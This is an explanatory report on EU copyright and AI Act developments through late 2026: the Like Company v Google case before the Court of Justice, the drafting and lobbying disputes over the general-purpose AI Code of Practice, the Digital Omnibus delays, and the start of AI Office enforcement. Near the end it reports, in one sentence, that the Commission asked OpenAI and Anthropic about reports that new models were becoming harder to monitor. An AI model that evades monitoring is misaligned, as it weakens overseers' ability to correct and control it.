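The first case on generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice shows how much the lack of information can matter. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news portals, is suing Google over its chatbot Gemini. It alleges that Google trained Gemini's models on its articles and reproduced the articles in the chatbot's answers between June 2023 and May 2024. Rijo (2026) points out in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that the claim rests on a separate right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, rather than on copyright in the articles.

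Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the Court's judges before they rule, delivered his Opinion on 3 November 2026. He advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026). One reason was the lack of evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. The other was that training is not an "online use" of a press publication.

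Szpunar nevertheless took the view that the text and data mining exception generally covers training. This supports the signatories' main argument of 2023 only weakly, because the Opinion does not bind the judges and Szpunar cautioned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional. Cornelißen reports that when Szpunar considered how rightsholders could check that developers respected their opt-outs, he pointed to the AI Act's training summary, the kind of additional requirement that the signatories had called unnecessary.

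Most of Szpunar's advice concerned the chatbot's answers. When Gemini looks up a news article to answer a question, Google may infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot gets past a paywall or similar barrier, or if the answer copies the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Anyone may repeat the facts. Like Company's example was an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini's summary included the dimensions of a pool that the article never mentioned. According to Rijo, Szpunar thought this example probably did not meet his test.

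The Court of Justice has yet to rule in *Like Company*, and if it follows Advocate General Szpunar's advice, it will leave the question of training open. João Pedro Quintais notes in *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2026) that two more Hungarian cases on generative AI and copyright are pending before the Court. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights society. It held that a model that had memorised song lyrics contained copies of them, and that the text and data mining exception did not cover those copies.

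### Proposals to change the copyright rules

Parliament voted on 10 March 2026, without waiting for the Court, to urge new rules protecting creative works from AI training (Euronews, *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright*, 2026). The vote did not change the law, since only the Commission can propose EU legislation of this kind. On 1 December, Parliament's culture committee recommended to the Commission, by 21 votes with three abstentions, that human creativity come first in Europe's AI strategy for the cultural sector (Schlinger, *Europaparlament will KI-Strategie der EU auf menschliche Kreativität ausrichten*, 2026).

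The Commission has moved more cautiously, consulting rightsholders, AI companies and others from 29 September to 3 November 2026 on whether to strengthen the copyright framework, according to its announcement, *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis*. The questionnaire, *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment*, has sections on licensing, enforcement and AI imitations of performers.

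The Commission wants creators to be better paid and AI developers to have easier access to protected content. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), a discussion paper from a digital policy group, argues that these aims conflict. Stricter opt-outs make data harder to get, while a broader exception leaves rightsholders unpaid. In Open Future's view, individual licences don't resolve the conflict, because the largest developers sign them with the largest rightsholders and most training content belongs to others. The paper proposes a collective payment system tied to model training. This would go well beyond the existing framework that ITI and its co-signatories defended in 2023, but small publishers would not have to prove that a developer had used their articles.

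## The drafting of the Code and the timing of the AI Act

Critics objected to how the experts wrote the Code as well as to what it required. Google complained that other participants outnumbered the model developers, while campaign groups complained that the developers had better access to the drafters. Companies and governments also argued over whether to postpone the Act, because the Code and other guidance were late.

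### How the experts drafted the Code

The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the Code. It looked for expertise, experience and independence, including an absence of financial interests, according to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The chairs led four working groups. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, count nearly 1,000 stakeholders in these groups. But Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, reports that more than 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest and the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations.

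Most of them could influence the text through written comments and online meetings. The drafters received 427 submissions to an opening consultation that closed in September 2024, then 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. Companies that make general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the chairs. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list, which suggests a little over 30 companies in all. The list included the French developer Mistral as well as Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have all been ITI members at some point.

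ITI's May 2025 objections and Leto Barone's published remarks on the final Code concerned the Code's content and timing, not how the experts produced it. CCIA made the industry's complaint about the process.

### The dispute over access

In *EU's GPAI Code*, a statement issued on 19 December 2024, the day the second draft appeared, CCIA Europe complained that stakeholders had only 10 days to review the first draft. It also doubted that the drafters could have considered hundreds of responses within two weeks. The dates largely support that doubt. The official survey form, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, set a deadline of 28 November, so the drafters had three weeks rather than two, but they still had to get through about 17 submissions a day while rewriting the text.

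CCIA also objected that the experts were reviving ideas the legislators had rejected, such as different treatment for small and large developers. It warned that the Code could become an "undemocratic vehicle" for overturning the Act.

Corporate Europe Observatory and its partner LobbyControl found that the process favoured large technology companies. They relied on interviews with insiders, several of them anonymous, and on lobby papers they had obtained. In the general meetings, participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or post comments, and could react to other speakers only with emojis. Sources said they never received minutes of the provider workshops, despite a commitment to share them. Civil-society groups got a workshop of their own only after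 the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19 said the organisers told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

Google was right about the numbers, since about 30 of the nearly 400 organisations were providers. But unlike most of the others, the providers could talk to the people writing the Code. There is a reasonable case for such meetings, because the providers would have to carry out the measures and knew which were practical. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, as the Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society. None of this justifies withholding the minutes, because without them the other participants could not respond to what the companies had told the chairs.

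It is harder to show that this access changed the text. The investigators' best example is two lobby papers in which Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk. The third draft made that change. But the companies sent these papers to member states, so they are not evidence of what happened in the workshops, and the drafters gave their own legal reasons for the change. The final Code also kept the outside evaluators that the industry had opposed.

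The campaigners also raised concerns about Wavestone, Intellera and the think tank CEPS, the consultants who supported the AI Office. Wavestone was helping Microsoft promote its Copilot assistant to French companies. Accenture, a partner of several model providers, had bought Intellera, and CEPS had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. According to insiders, the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters, which would have given the consultants some influence over what the drafters noticed. But the investigators cited no slanted summaries, and Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said such ties did not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudswoman in June 2025.

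The two sides agreed more than they acknowledged that the drafting was rushed. The European Writers' Council complained to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, about a "rushed procedure", and CCIA had made a similar complaint. Short deadlines were harder on civil-society groups, many of which had one or two people following the whole process, than on companies with large policy teams.

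### The calls for delay in 2025

*Putting Simplification into Action*, which ITI co-signed, asked the Commission to ensure that the timelines gave companies "sufficient time to comply". It did not specify a period or ask for a pause, but others soon did. On 5 June 2025 the Czech deputy industry minister, Jan Kavalirek, proposed a two-year delay to every part of the Act not yet in place, according to Andrews in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*. On 26 June CCIA Europe called for a "stop-the-clock" intervention until the missing standards and guidance were ready.

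The chief executives of nearly 50 large European companies then asked on 3 July for a two-year pause on both the GPAI duties and the high-risk rules, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Siemens, an ITI member in 2022, was among the companies. Neither its signature nor CCIA's statement commits ITI to supporting a pause.

Supporters of a delay argued that companies could not prepare for rules whose details did not exist. When CCIA called for a delay, the GPAI duties were five weeks away and providers had neither the final Code nor guidelines on which models counted as general-purpose. The high-risk rules were more than a year away, but their technical standards were also late. Without a harmonised standard, a company selling a hiring tool has to work out for itself what "robustness" or "human oversight" requires, and may have to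 redo the work when the standard is published.

More than 50 organisations, including Access Now, CDT's European office and the consumer federation BEUC, opposed any delay in a letter to Virkkunen that July. They warned that reopening or postponing the Act would undermine key accountability mechanisms (Kroet, 2025, *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act*). They also said nobody had produced credible evidence that deregulation was necessary or would work. In the hiring example, a delay saves the software company some money but leaves job applicants without the Act's protections for longer.

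Virkkunen told ministers on 5 June that she would not rule out postponing parts of the Act if standards and guidelines were late, but she also said that talk of a delay had created uncertainty and made companies less willing to engage. Kai Zenner, chief of staff to the German MEP Axel Voss, had some sympathy with the companies, because Voss and others had warned during the trilogue that the deadlines were too short. He still thought the worst outcome would be for the EU to appear to abandon its plans at the first sign of opposition. He pointed out that any change would have to go back through the legislative process, which made a pause before August 2025 unlikely.

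For general-purpose models, the Commission had a fairly good but incomplete answer to the objection. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier pointed to the later enforcement dates, which gave providers at least a year without the risk of a fine. However, a provider that fell short in that first year would still be breaking the law.

The Commission kept to its date, announcing on 1 August 2025 that the GPAI duties would apply from the next day. PubAffairs Bruxelles reprinted the announcement as *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. By then the Commission had published the missing guidelines, under which a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations, a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk. The guidelines were still outstanding when the Code came out on 10 July, so providers with models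 near the 10²³ threshold had at most about three weeks to study them. Mistral, whose chief executive had signed the letter asking for two more years, is on the Commission's list of companies that signed the Code.

### ITI's requests on the Digital Omnibus

In the Digital Omnibus on AI, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules because the standards were still unfinished. In April 2026, ITI and 14 other associations set out what they wanted from the final negotiations in the *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The negotiators reached a deal in May, and the resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would otherwise have begun.

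| Position in the April 2026 statement | Final law |
|---|---|
| Fixed dates for high-risk duties | Adopted: 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| 12 months' grace for machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, Article 50(2) | Four months, until 2 December 2026 |
| The same grace period for new systems | Not adopted |
| A grace period for the labelling duties in Article 50(4), which cover deepfakes | Not adopted |
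| No registration for systems not classed as high-risk | Not adopted, but providers submit less information |
| Leave AI in regulated products mainly to the laws on those products | Adopted for machinery only |

The fixed dates were the associations' clearest success, but Parliament and the member states had both accepted them before the April statement. The legislators' stated reason was that late standards and late national authorities would have raised the cost of complying, which is largely the argument CCIA and the chief executives had made in 2025. A company selling a hiring tool gained 16 months. It may gain more, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin can still be sold without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The organisations that wrote to Virkkunen therefore lost more than the 16 months.

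The deadline for marking depends on when a product was launched. A company whose image generator was on the market in June 2026 had until 2 December to add marks that software can detect. If it launched one in September, it had to include the marks from the start, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) confirms. The legislators wanted to let existing providers adapt without disrupting the market, which is hardly a reason to delay the requirement for products not yet on sale.

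The associations wanted new products included for a different reason, which was that nobody could design for duties the AI Office had not yet explained. After the May deal, CCIA Europe complained in *AI Omnibus* (2026) that the guidelines and a separate code of practice on labelling would be ready only around the time the rules took effect. The complaint was fair for a company finishing a product that summer, though it would have weakened with each month of a 12-month period. More than 180 organisations had signed the labelling code by early August.

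The registration dispute concerns systems in high-risk fields that their providers judge to pose no significant risk. An example might be software that only puts job applications into a common format. The associations wanted to exempt such systems from registration in the EU's public database, as the Commission had proposed. They argued that registration burdened companies and authorities out of proportion to the risk. The legislators called registration "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability, and shortened the registration form instead.

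They had a good reason to keep it. The provider judges its own system, and if it wrongly decides that the system is not high-risk, it avoids all the high-risk duties. It must document its reasoning and show this to a national authority on request, but an authority will not request it for a system it has never heard of.

The last request in the table concerned products such as lifts, toys and medical devices, which already have their own safety laws. The associations backed an amendment from Parliament that would have moved all the product laws in one part of the Act's Annex I to another part, where the high-risk requirements apply to manufacturers through the product law rather than directly. The final law moves only the machinery rules, and requires the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to them by August 2028. For the other products, the Commission must specify by August 2027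 where existing law already gives equal protection, so that manufacturers need not meet the same requirement twice. This partly meets the associations' aim of avoiding duplication.

The signatories also supported a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and the legislators added one. CCIA was unimpressed with the package as a whole. De Champris spoke of "minimal improvements", and the association called postponing the high-risk duties the bare minimum.

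### Enforcement since August 2026

The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed the next day. Also on 2 August, the bans on certain AI practices became enforceable and most of the transparency rules began to apply.

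The AI Office can now demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion.

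The AI Office unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff at the end of July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In the Omnibus, legislators called on the Commission to provide enough permanent staff with technical expertise. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and the national authorities. The AI Office has also opened a channel through which downstream providers can report the companies that supply their models, and some ITI members could use it against others.

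The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the Office, had found it very cooperative until then and describes a change of approach in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office assumed in its requests that providers had already drafted their documentation and had either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their additional duties under Article 55.

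In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

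Civil-society groups that had argued against delaying the Act now wanted it enforced. In an open letter to EU leaders that month, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or the removal of models from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including figures for training compute and the results of safety evaluations.
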